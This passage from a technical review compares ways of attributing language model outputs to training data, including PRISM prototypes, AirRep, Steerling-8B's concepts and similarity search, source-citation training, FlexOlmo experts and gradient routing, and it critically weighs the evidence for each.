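The fall in M's condition number to 456 is only indirect evidence, because the theorem concerns I + M. If M had eigenvalues of 0.000001 and 1, its condition number would be a million, but that of I + M would be about 2. The drop in M's largest eigenvalues as clustering became stronger is better evidence. The starting figure also depends on a choice the paper doesn't state. By its definition, every stiffness is zero when the clustering losses have zero weight, so M can't be calculated. The researchers presumably used other weights to measure the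 model trained without those losses.

Ley and colleagues compare clustering to damping, the constant that post-hoc methods add to the curvature in every direction. Damping changes the attributions for a model that has already been trained. The clustering losses are part of the training objective, so their curvature belongs in the Hessian, but training with them produces a different model.

### What the calculation holds fixed

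The theorems and the score describe very small changes to the prototypes under these assumptions:

- Every training position keeps the same set of active prototypes, although a real change could push one out of the top k.
- In the clustering losses, each prototype keeps the same closest context and each context keeps the same closest prototype. Ley and colleagues call this fixing the winners.
- The activations stay constant in the reconstruction and cross-entropy losses, although moving a prototype changes its similarity to the context.
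- The backbone, the output head and the residual stay the same.

Theorem 4.1 also leaves out the cross-entropy loss. Under the same assumptions, cross-entropy would link the same pairs of prototypes as the reconstruction loss does, with strengths that depend on the predicted probabilities. The theorem is therefore exact for only part of the training objective, and the blocks it describes are only part of the full curvature.

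Holding the residual fixed has a larger effect on what the score means. The residual is whatever the prototypes miss, so if training moved a prototype but not the backbone, the residual would offset the move and the prediction would not change. The score is nonzero only because the calculation holds the residual fixed. It estimates how the prototypes' part of the prediction would respond, which can differ from how the whole model would respond.

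A training example can change PRISM's output only by changing the backbone or the output head, and the score doesn't measure either change. If encyclopedia articles led the backbone to represent wrens and robins similarly, they would get no credit for it. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can also change the backbone, and they suggest placing prototypes in earlier layers to track some of this change.

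### Storing the training side in advance

Searching a training set with influence functions normally takes a backward pass over the entire dataset. Wang and colleagues point out that this pass can be a substantial part of the computation. PRISM instead stores a short record for each training position, containing the active prototypes, their activations, the next token and a compact summary of the probabilities that the prototypes predict. For a new query, the program calculates the query direction once and combines it with the stored records, without running the model over the training text again.

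Ley and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter PRISM model trained on TinyStories. For five query contexts with four to eight target tokens each, they scored individual training tokens and combined the scores to rank training sequences. Their reference was the full prototype score, which uses complete gradients and solves for the whole prototype Hessian. The fast version they compared with it used cached records and only each prototype's stiffness.

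The fast version kept about 80% of the sequences in the top 5% of the full ranking, whereas a random ranking would keep about 5%. It also did better than a version with complete gradients and no curvature correction, so the stiffness values are useful. These results support the approximation, but the top 5% of a million stories is 50,000 stories. Two rankings could share 80% of those and still put different stories in the top ten, which a user would read. The test also covers at most 40 target tokens from simple stories.

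On the same 20 GB graphics processor, the cached score was 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC, the standard approximation for influence functions. Restricting the calculation to prototypes without caching was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC, so almost all the speedup comes from caching. Ley and colleagues expect the speedup to range from 100 to 1,000 times, depending on the model and hardware.

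The comparison leaves out the first pass over the training text, which is needed to build the cache. The savings would therefore be small for a single question but large for thousands of questions about the same model. Post-hoc methods can also store their work, as TRAK and LoRIF do with shortened gradients. PRISM's advantage is that most prototype gradients are exactly zero, so its records can be small without random compression. At equal storage, the PRISM cache recovered more of the top sequences than randomly compressed EK-FAC gradients did.

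### What agreement with EK-FAC can show

The prototype rankings overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, and more so when the prototype score included curvature. Because EK-FAC uses the gradients of the whole network, the overlap is evidence that the prototypes preserve some information about training that isn't limited to the output layer. It also makes it less likely that the ranking reflects only shared prototypes. Ley and colleagues treat EK-FAC as a strong reference, but explicitly not as the truth.

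Agreement with a reference ranking such as EK-FAC's is weak evidence of accuracy unless the reference's accuracy is known. Suppose that 100 training examples matter most and EK-FAC's top 100 includes 50 of them. If a prototype model's top 100 shares 50 examples with EK-FAC's, it could include all 100 important examples, if the shared 50 are EK-FAC's correct choices and the other 50 are the ones EK-FAC missed. It could also include none, if the shared 50 are EK-FAC's mistakes and the other 50 are wrong too.

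EK-FAC has known errors. Wang and colleagues describe its inverse-Hessian calculation as biased, and more computation can't remove the bias because it comes from simplifying the curvature. Its scores correlate only modestly with retraining results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared in EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. In their own tests, the correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC did not clearly improve attribution.

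The two methods also share some assumptions, which makes them more likely to agree. Both start from gradients of the finished model and estimate small changes around it. Schoenegger and Roth found that even when methods use different sources of information, their agreement on individual examples seemed to come from a mix of shared words, artefacts of the prompts, and similarities in structure and behaviour. Overlapping rankings can therefore reflect easily detected features as well as real influence. Ley and colleagues did not test the prototype score against retraining.

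### From token scores to documents

PRISM scores one training token for one predicted token, but a user usually wants to know which documents contributed to a sentence or a whole answer. The method of combining token scores can change which document ranks first. Suppose a long document has 200 tokens that score 0.01 each and a short one has three tokens that score 0.5 each. Adding all the scores puts the long document first, with 2 against 1.5. Adding only the three highest scores from each document puts the short one first, with 1.5 against 0.03.

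*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) supports the second approach. Its benchmark keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the corpus at a time. Attribution methods performed worse when the corpus contained redundant documents and distractors, and better when they combined only the highest token scores in each document. The paper tested other gradient methods, so its result suggests a sensible default for PRISM but doesn't show that PRISM's document rankings are good.

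Ley and colleagues describe attribution to whole documents as future work. They expect support for memorised text to come from a few sources across several neighbouring tokens, and support for common phrases to come from many documents. Simply adding up token scores could make a page full of common phrases look like an important source.

### Learning to predict measured effects

Sun and colleagues' AirRep also compares vectors instead of large gradients, but it learns those vectors from training experiments. Its encoder is a separate model with 30 million parameters that turns each text into a vector of 384 numbers. To create the encoder's training data, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples. They then measured how well each fine-tuned model predicted a set of other texts.

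The encoder learns from pairs of subsets to give a higher score, for a given test text, to the subset that produced the lower loss. Training ignores pairs with almost equal losses, since chance could have decided the order, and gives more weight to larger differences, up to a limit. AirRep also learns to give more weight to examples with a stronger match to the test text, positive or negative, when it scores a subset, whereas most methods add up the individual scores.

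Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on four fine-tuning datasets held out from its training. The table gives linear datamodeling scores multiplied by 100. LoGra, an influence method that uses compressed gradients, was the best of the gradient methods.

| Dataset | LoGra | AirRep |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 19.75 | 21.11 |
| Alpaca | 12.38 | 22.58 |
| Tulu | 14.88 | 15.14 |
| SafeRLHF | 26.82 | 46.08 |
| Average | 18.45 | 26.23 |

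AirRep was about 80 times faster than LoGra and used about one-fiftieth of the storage. Its lead is large on two datasets and small on the other two, and its average score of 26 is still far from reliable prediction. The benefit of learning from experiments is clearer. The encoder scored only 7.65 before this training and 19.82 after training with ordinary averaging, and the uneven weighting added another 6.41 points.

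The experiments took about 20 hours on eight A100 processors, and training the encoder took another five. A developer can spread this computing time over many searches. Even when a smaller version of AirRep was trained from scratch for one task, it used less total computation than a comparable LoGra setup once there were more than about 475,000 training examples.

AirRep can learn only from effects that occur in its experiments. In one test, Sun and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same label as the test example. Training raised accuracy from 51% to 86% on FLAN, where the labels are types of task, but lowered it from 91% to 87% on SafeRLHF, where the labels mark answers as safe or unsafe. The researchers think accuracy fell on SafeRLHF because the conversations used to train AirRep contained no harmful content. They have tested AirRep only on fine-tuning,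 so its accuracy on pretraining data is unknown.

AirRep's targets come from models whose whole networks changed during fine-tuning, so they include effects that PRISM's score leaves out. Once trained, AirRep takes only the texts as input, not the model being explained. This makes it convenient to reuse, and the same encoder, trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, did about as well as the best gradient methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters. But like exact matching, it can't show that two models learned the same sentence in different ways. PRISM's score uses the prototypes that were active in the model being explained, although no training experiment has shown that the score predicts the training examples' effects. Ley and colleagues suggest combining the methods by training prototype records to match measured effects like those in AirRep's targets.

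## Adding labelled concepts and a search over the training text

People interpret a PRISM prototype after training, by reading the contexts near it. Guide Labs instead chose labels before training Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model it released in February 2026. The company drew up 33,732 labels for topics and styles, which it calls concepts, and trained the model to predict words partly through them. It also built a search that finds passages in the training text similar to one the model has written.

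The model uses the labelled concepts to calculate every word. The search starts after the model has finished writing and compares vectors in a different model's space, so evidence for either method does not support the other.

### Splitting the hidden state into concepts

In the company's August 2026 technical report, Madsen and colleagues describe a concept module between the backbone and the output head. It has two small networks that take the hidden state h as input. The first gives each of the 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the concept is present. The second does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which start without labels and acquire their meanings during training.

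Every concept also has a learned direction, a list of 4,096 numbers like the hidden state itself. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results, separately for the known concepts (K) and the unknown ones (U):

k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ  and  û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

Whatever these two sums miss is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. The output head receives the total of all three parts, so the logit of a token y, whose row in the output head is W_y, also has three parts:

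logit of y = W_y · k̂ + W_y · û + W_y · ε

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) and the vocabulary contains only "nest" and "house", with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A known concept, "bird behaviour", has the direction (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9. An unknown concept has the direction (1, 1) and an activation of 0.6.

| Part | Vector | Logit of "nest" | Logit of "house" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
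| Unknown concept | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Residual | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The probability of "nest" is 0.88. Without the known concept it would fall to 0.55, but without the unknown concept it would stay at 0.88, because that concept adds the same amount to both words.

As in PRISM, the residual makes the split exact by definition, so exactness proves little. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure the concept contribution, the share of a logit's total magnitude that comes from known and unknown concepts. In the example it is 2.4 / 3, or 80%. Steerling's average was 85% after pretraining and 88% after mid-training, a shorter second stage. These figures are high, but they combine labelled and unlabelled concepts and include contributions that don't affect which word scores highest.

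*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version with no residual. Its module passes only k̂ + û to the output head, so every prediction has to go through concepts. When the company later compared the two versions in a smaller model, the one without a residual was much worse at predicting text. It scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, against 0.36 with the residual. The company kept the residual and accepted that part of each prediction would not go through concepts.

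The design saves memory by storing the unknown concepts' directions as the product of two thin matrices. This made them about 15 times smaller but lowered the concept contribution in the test model from about 0.90 to 0.80. To keep explanations readable, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token. The full explanation of one token can still include up to 160 concepts, most of them without an Atlas label.

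### Where the 33,732 labels came from

The labels had to exist before training could start. Guide Labs' *Atlas* says that existing label sets, made for tasks such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, are too narrow for a model trained on web pages, code, mathematics and science. The company therefore built its own pipeline, also called Atlas, which works in three stages.

In the first stage, Atlas cut 6.6 million sampled documents into 44 million chunks. A chunk is a run of whole sentences, about 150 tokens long in ordinary text and 256 in mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For a passage about a fishing trip in the Pokémon cartoon, the tags included "anime", "fishing-techniques" and "lighthearted". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

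The second stage reduced the tags to a usable list. An embedding model turned each distinct tag into a vector, placing similar tags close together, and a clustering program sorted the vectors into 80,000 groups. Tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" belong in the same group. Atlas discarded about 17,000 groups that Mistral had rated incoherent, and Mistral gave each of the others a name and a one-sentence description. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates left about 33,606 topics. The company added about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732.

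For the third stage, Guide Labs trained an annotator, a much smaller model that could label text quickly. It learned from 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. The annotator turned each chunk into a vector in order to label it, and the company saved these vectors for the search.

The labels became less accurate at each step. Madsen and colleagues had Mistral rate how strongly each label applied to its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50 and the annotator's labels 2.94, just below "moderately present". They counted a 2, meaning a weak or tangential connection, as a success. Mistral had also written the tags and names it was rating. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 higher, which is reassuring, but those samples had only 50 chunks. A separate human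 study found that the concept names are generally understandable, but this doesn't show that the annotator attached them to the right text.

### Training the model to use its concepts

Steerling is a masked diffusion model. During training, a random share of the tokens is hidden and the model learns to fill them in. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and repeatedly fills in the one it is most confident about until the block is complete, rather than working strictly from left to right. Each token can use information from anywhere in its own block and from earlier blocks, but not from later ones. This pattern, called block-causal attention, lets the program reuse its work on finished blocks. Guide Labs chose masked diffusion partly because a concept usually covers a phrase rather than a single word. The concept module doesn't require diffusion, though, and Madsen and colleagues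 also added it to ordinary next-token models.

Four losses, all with equal weight, train the model:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the cross-entropy on the masked tokens. L_concept trains the known concepts to match the Atlas labels, which apply to a whole chunk without indicating which words express the concept. The model therefore combines a concept's activations kₜ at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that it appears at least once:

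k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − kₜ)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. If the chunk has the label, the loss is −ln 0.784 = 0.24. Raising the third activation to 0.99 would bring the loss close to zero whatever the other two were. The model can therefore get a low loss by activating the concept at a single token, even one barely related to it, so this training doesn't guarantee where in a passage a concept activates.

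The formula also treats a concept as absent when its label is missing, so if the annotator overlooks a concept, the loss trains the model not to detect it. Ismail and colleagues, however, describe the labels as reliable only when present, with everything else "unknown".

L_rec, the reconstruction loss, trains the unknown concepts to supply what the correct known concepts leave out. In the example above, if "bird behaviour" is a correct label, its full contribution is (2, 0), which leaves (1, 1) for the unknown concepts. They produced (0.6, 0.6), so the loss is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. This loss changes only the network that detects unknown concepts and their directions, whereas PRISM's extra losses also change the backbone.

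Without a further constraint, the unknown concepts could duplicate the known ones, and a topic's influence would then be divided between a labelled concept and several unlabelled ones. The independence loss discourages this:

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(N − 1))

Φ and Ψ contain the known and unknown contributions at N masked positions, after subtracting their averages, and d is the length of the hidden state. The loss is high when the two rise and fall together, but it can miss other relationships. If the known contribution takes the values −1, 0 and 1 while the unknown one takes 1, 0 and 1, the loss is zero, even though the known contribution completely determines the unknown one. Madsen and colleagues defend this linear measure on the grounds that the contributions to a logit add up. That is a fair reason to use it to separate the sums, but an unknown concept can still carry information about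 a labelled topic.

### Teacher forcing and residual dropout

Early in training, the model detects concepts poorly, so teacher forcing randomly replaces its guesses with the correct labels before the output head makes a prediction. The probability of replacement fell from 1 to 0.5 during pretraining and to zero in mid-training, because the finished model has to work without labels. For the unknown concepts, which have no labels, the replacement is the target from the reconstruction loss.

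Teacher forcing also protects the meaning of the labels. When predictions depend on the model's own activations, the language-modelling loss can cause a concept to encode extra information that helps prediction, a problem known as concept leakage. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might also come to encode gender. In a small-scale test, Madsen and colleagues lowered the probability of teacher forcing for the known concepts to zero during pretraining. The model's accuracy didn't change, but the match between the concepts' labels and the words they made more likely levelled off at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5.

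Residual dropout randomly removes part of the residual during training, at a rate of 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 afterwards. Training the model to predict with less of the residual encourages it to put useful information into the concepts. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

Keeping known and unknown concepts separate was harder. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavier masking and less teacher forcing. During mid-training, they used lighter masking and added a term to keep the residual separate from the known concepts too, and the loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55. It then rose to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions. The known and unknown concepts therefore overlap most in the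 version that answers questions, the one most people would want explained.

### Searching 11 billion chunks

A concept is too broad to identify a single training example. Even if each of the 11 billion chunks were labelled with only one concept, the average concept would apply to about 330,000 of them. Guide Labs therefore built the search as a separate system.

Its index contains the vectors from the annotator's encoder, one list of 1,024 numbers for each chunk. Comparing a query with all 11 billion vectors would be too slow, so the index groups them into clusters and a search checks only the nearest few. The index compresses each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 by cutting it into pieces and replacing each piece with the closest match from a small table.

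When a user asks about an output, the program follows these steps:

1. It splits the output into chunks, using an end-of-chunk marker that Steerling learned in training.
2. It runs each chunk through Steerling and averages the results over all the chunk's tokens, which gives one vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. It passes this vector through a projection, a small network with about 15 million parameters, which converts it into 1,024 numbers that can be compared with the index.
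4. It finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and returns their chunks, with links to the source documents.

Madsen and colleagues build the vector in the second step from the known, unknown and residual parts. Its length of 4,096 suggests that they add these parts together. If so, the result is the ordinary hidden state, the split into concepts makes no difference to the search, and the same four steps would work with a dense model.

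The averaging also limits how precise the results can be. Every token in a chunk shares the same query and so gets the same list of sources. If Steerling writes 100 words about a painter and gets one date wrong, the search will probably return passages about the painter, whether or not they contain the wrong date.

It is also unclear exactly which training text the index covers. Madsen and colleagues count 11.1 billion chunks in the 1.24 trillion tokens of the pretraining corpus alone. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* gives 11 billion chunks for all 1.35 trillion tokens of training, which would include mid-training. Mid-training added mathematics problems and instruction data that were not in the original corpus. If the index leaves them out, the search can't find the source of anything the model learned from them.

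### What the search test measures

Guide Labs tested the index by searching for each of 1,000 chunks already in it. The chunk itself was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the compression and clustering lose little information, although searching for a stored chunk is the easiest case because an exact match exists.

The test used the annotator's own vectors as queries, so it didn't involve Steerling or the projection. A real query starts as a hidden state in Steerling and has to pass through the projection first. The appendix on training-data attribution describes the projection's size and training but reports no test of its accuracy.

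A small error in the projection could change the search results considerably. Suppose the correct query vector is (1, 0), and the index contains chunk A at (0.96, 0.28) and chunk B at (0.6, 0.8). A should rank first, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to B's 0.6. If the projection produces (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.8 with the correct vector, A scores 0.936 and B scores 0.96, so B ranks first. With 11 billion chunks, many candidates will have nearly equal scores, and even smaller errors could change the top ten.

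A better test would be to run chunks of the training text through Steerling and the projection, and check whether the search finds them again. This would cover all the steps, and the company already has everything it needs to do it.

### Whose idea of similarity the search uses

Madsen and colleagues give two inconsistent accounts of the search. They first argue that retrieving similar examples is meaningful if the scores reflect the model's actual representation, and that this holds by construction when the search uses the same encoder as the prediction. But they later explain that "a different model" produced the vectors in their system's index, which is why they need the projection. The search is therefore not faithful by construction under their own criterion.

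The projection's training makes the problem worse. Its loss is

L = 1 − cos(ê, e*)

where ê is the projection's output and e* is the vector that the embedding model gives to the same text. A perfect projection would therefore reproduce the embedding model's vector exactly. The search would return the same passages if the company skipped Steerling and gave the output text directly to the embedding model, and it would work equally well on a paragraph written by a person. Steerling's own view of the text can affect the results only where the projection fails to match its target.

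Guide Labs chose this design because the annotator had already produced a vector for every chunk, so building the index required no further passes over the corpus. Running Steerling itself over all the training text would have produced an index in the model's own space, with no need for a projection. But it would have taken roughly a third of the computation used for pretraining, since a training step takes about three times as much computation as a prediction alone.

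Steerling's concept attribution is attribution by construction, but its training-data attribution is much closer to a post-hoc method. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the data attribution scores, unlike the concept attribution scores, do not come from the model's own computation.

### Why the company settled for similarity

The main reason Madsen and colleagues give is scale. They call the inverse Hessian in influence functions intractable for a model and corpus of this size, but approximate methods avoid the exact calculation. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search more than 160 billion tokens for the examples that influenced a model with 8 billion parameters, without sampling or filtering the corpus first. That model was as large as Steerling, and the corpus was about an eighth the size of Steerling's. Their work suggests that an influence search over Steerling's corpus would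 be possible, though it would take a lot of computation.

Madsen and colleagues also argue that searching by similarity suits Steerling especially well, because its training organises hidden states around concepts, so passages about the same concepts should lie close together. The argument is weaker because the search uses the annotator's encoder rather than Steerling's hidden states. It may still apply in part, since that encoder also learned from concept labels and probably places passages with the same labels near each other. That would help a user find text on the same subject, whether or not the model learned from it.

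### From "any token" to similar text

Guide Labs' public claims went further than this. In its release post of 23 February 2026, the company introduced Steerling as the first interpretable model that can trace "any token it generates" to its training data, and said that the traced data "drove the output". The demonstration on the same page showed only how the concepts in a passage were distributed across collections such as arXiv and Wikipedia. In March, an updated version of the chief executive's essay in *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) promised "full training data traceability".

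The wording became more careful in June, when the page announcing the technical report by Madsen and colleagues referred to the training data that an output "resembles". The August report's disclaimer about influence appears under the heading "Similarity not causation", and the report later calls the search a scalable proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". Even so, the section on the search opens with the question of which training examples are "most influential". *Alignment Without Retraining* has the same ambiguity. It describes both finding the semantically closest documents and tracing an output to the documents "that shaped it".

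The method supports only the August report's narrower claim. For any passage, the search can return training text that an embedding model scores as similar, which can help a reader check a fact or look for a possible source. Calling the search a proxy for influence is a stronger claim, and the proxy is useful only if its results tend to agree with actual influence. The company has not published a comparison of its search results with the effects of retraining, or even with influence scores.

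Outside researchers have limited means of making that comparison. Steerling's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can examine the concept module directly. But the accompanying software package from Guide Labs only traces outputs to concepts and to words in the prompt, and the company asks anyone interested in training-data attribution to contact it. In June 2026, Guide Labs began offering the search through Clarity, an invitation-only online platform. All published figures on the search come from Guide Labs.

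## Tying knowledge to named sources during training

PRISM and Steerling learn from text without using any record of which document it came from, so finding a source takes a separate search afterwards. Developers who keep such a record can use it during training, either to teach the model to name a source after each answer or to give each source its own parameters, which can later be switched off. Both methods attribute an answer to a document or a whole collection rather than to a single token and its context.

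### Teaching a model to name its source

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, taught a model to cite 100,000 invented documents. Each document contained facts about two to four fictitious people, and its identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. The researchers inserted the identifiers into the documents and continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on them. In a second stage, they trained it on questions followed by the answer and the identifier of the supporting document. These questions covered only half of the documents, so the researchers could use the other half to test whether the model had learned to cite documents beyond those covered by the training questions.

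The model cited the other half poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. An identifier at the end teaches the model to predict it from the whole document, but a question contains only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, and the model ranked the right document first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. But repetition added about 80% more training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A compromise was to put the identifier at the end and train the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it. This harmed the prediction of ordinary text less but made each answer longer.

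The model also needed training on several versions of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations, presumably because each copy came with a different identifier. The surnames helped somewhat, since accuracy fell to 39.8% with random eight-digit identifiers, but they don't explain most of the result.

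### From invented biographies to real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the same two stages on about 392 million tokens from Wikipedia, the web, scientific papers and a set of invented documents, using titles as identifiers. On these longer and more varied texts, repeating the title after each fact barely helped. Their solution, Active Indexing, uses language models to write two kinds of extra training text. "Forward" examples name a document and ask about its contents. "Backward" examples combine passages from two to four documents into a question and an answer that cites a title for each claim. The extra text totaled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original.

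The table gives citation precision, in per cent, for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the first two rows, a citation counts as correct if the cited document supports the claim. In the last two, the cited document must be the one the question came from.

| Source of the documents | Second stage only | Title added to text | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
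| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Active Indexing greatly improved citations, but about seven in ten were still wrong. The Wikipedia row starts high because the model already knew many Wikipedia titles, which are often just the name of the subject. Larger models did better, and one with 14 billion parameters reached 40.9% on Wikipedia.

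A model learns the link between a document and its title more easily than it learns to use that link to name the source of an answer. In a separate experiment on the invented documents, a model that had repeatedly read each document with its title could name the title 74.6% of the time from the full text, but only 6.0% of the time when it had just a question and its own answer. Active Indexing raised these figures to 95.2% and 54.2%. Paraphrasing the documents without practice in citing them helped less.

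A model might also guess a title that sounds right. To test this, Huang and colleagues ranked all the titles by their similarity to each question and answer. Precision was 55.9% when the correct title was among the closest and 40.0% when hundreds of other titles were typically closer. Guessing from titles therefore helped, but the model had also learned links between facts and documents.

### Whether a written citation is attribution by construction

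These models still predict a source's name from shared parameters, as any dense model does. In both papers, the model can write only identifiers that exist, so it can't invent a reference but can still cite the wrong one. When asked how Boston was dealing with the digital divide, one model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", a document that sounds relevant but doesn't support the answer.

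Even a correct citation doesn't show where the model learned the fact. Huang and colleagues started with models already trained on a great deal of text, so a model could have learned a fact from one page during that training and the title of a different page later. They argue that Active Indexing solves this problem by presenting each fact together with its document's identifier, so that when the model writes the identifier, this is evidence both that the document supports the fact and that the model learned it there. Their baseline casts some doubt on this, because a model that had never seen the invented documents gave acceptable answers to 24.2% of the questions about them, compared with 31.9% after Active Indexing. Many of the correct answers may therefore not have depended on the documents the model cited.

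Khalifa and colleagues suggest that such citations are more faithful than retrieved ones because the citation mechanism is part of the model. But no part of the model belongs to the cited document, so nobody can disable that part to see whether the answer changes. The model learns to name sources, and its design does not guarantee that the source it names influenced the answer. The citations are mainly useful for giving readers a document to check, and ordinary retrieval does this better when it works well. On the invented documents, a retrieval system answered 62.2% of questions correctly when retrieval was good, but only 19.8% when it was poor.

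### Separate experts for separate owners

If sources have their own parameters, developers can switch those parameters off. This approach usually starts with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts on all the text. *DEMix Layers* (2021) instead assigned one expert in each layer to each domain, so users could add, combine or remove domains. The rest of the network still learned from every domain, so removing an expert could leave some of its domain's influence behind. The paper tested the design with only a few large domains.

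*FlexOlmo* avoids this problem by freezing everything the sources share. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. They then simulated seven data owners, with collections such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. Each owner copied the public model's expert and trained the copy on 50 billion tokens of their own text, alongside the frozen original. The attention layers also stayed frozen. Each owner also trained a vector that the router uses to score how well the expert suits a token. Combining the owners' work then only requires collecting the experts and their vectors. The finished model uses the four best-scoring experts out of eight for each token.

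A developer removes an owner by deleting that owner's expert and router vector. None of the remaining parameters was trained on the owner's text, so for these collections the result is exactly the model that retraining without that text would have produced.

An optional last step weakens this guarantee. It trains all the router vectors together on public documents chosen to resemble each owner's text, so the remaining vectors keep a slight trace of a deleted owner unless developers repeat the step. The public model's average benchmark score was 42.4, and the step raised the combined model's score only from 51.3 to 52.4. Developers who need a strict guarantee can therefore skip it with little loss in performance.

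When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. The possible drop in news writing was small, since the public model scored 76.0 without the news collection and the full model scored 80.7. The guarantee covers an owner's copy of a text, but the same facts may remain in the public text or in another owner's collection. In another test, a model that had never trained on the mathematics collection reproduced 0.1% of the documents sampled from it almost word for word, apparently because their openings made the rest predictable. FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%.

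### Routing a subject to reserved neurons

An owner needs a lot of text to train an expert. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), instead reserves a small part of an ordinary network for a chosen subject. If the subject is viruses, text labelled as being about viruses can change only the reserved neurons during training. Other text trains the network as usual, and all the neurons take part in each prediction.

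In their largest language test, the researchers used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and reserved 80 neurons in each of eight layers for 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Switching these neurons off did more damage on ordinary educational text, where the loss rose by 1.94, than on hazardous biology text, where it rose by 1.69. The damage became more specific to biology after the researchers repaired the model with a short period of training on ordinary text. Even after they then trained it on two biology documents to restore the knowledge, its loss stayed 0.18 above the original on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

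In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the general damage with selective gradient masking. Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved parameters. Those parameters are switched off for text that is clearly about something else, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text whose classification is uncertain can change all the parameters.

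They tested the method on Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. With these switched off, the model was worse at biology than models of the same general ability trained without the biology articles. The method reduced general performance about as much as a 5% cut in computation would. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of further training, about the same as for the models that had never seen the articles, but only 50 steps after a post-hoc unlearning method.

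Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage into the shared parameters in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they switched off the reserved part, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabeled text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

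Little leaked because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved neurons can predict text about a subject, they also reduce the error on unlabelled text about it, which leaves less for the shared neurons to learn. This is an advantage over deleting labelled documents when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge, because labels are never complete. It is a drawback for attribution, because if the biology neurons have also absorbed facts from unlabelled medical articles, the effect of switching them off will overstate what the labelled biology articles contributed.

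A similar approach works in much larger models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts in existing mixture-of-experts models. In a Qwen3.5 model, removing these experts lowered the score on a hazardous-biology test from 80.8% to 32.4%, not far above guessing, while general knowledge fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. The experts are again divided by subject, so removing them can't show which documents taught the model that subject.

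### A set of neurons for every article

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made the unit much smaller by treating each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a source. In each layer of their 1-billion-parameter model, 500 neurons are active for all text, and another 8,000 form a pool of "sinks". An article's title determines a pseudo-random set of 100 sinks, and each sink is active only for the articles whose sets include it. All articles share attention and the other parts of the network.

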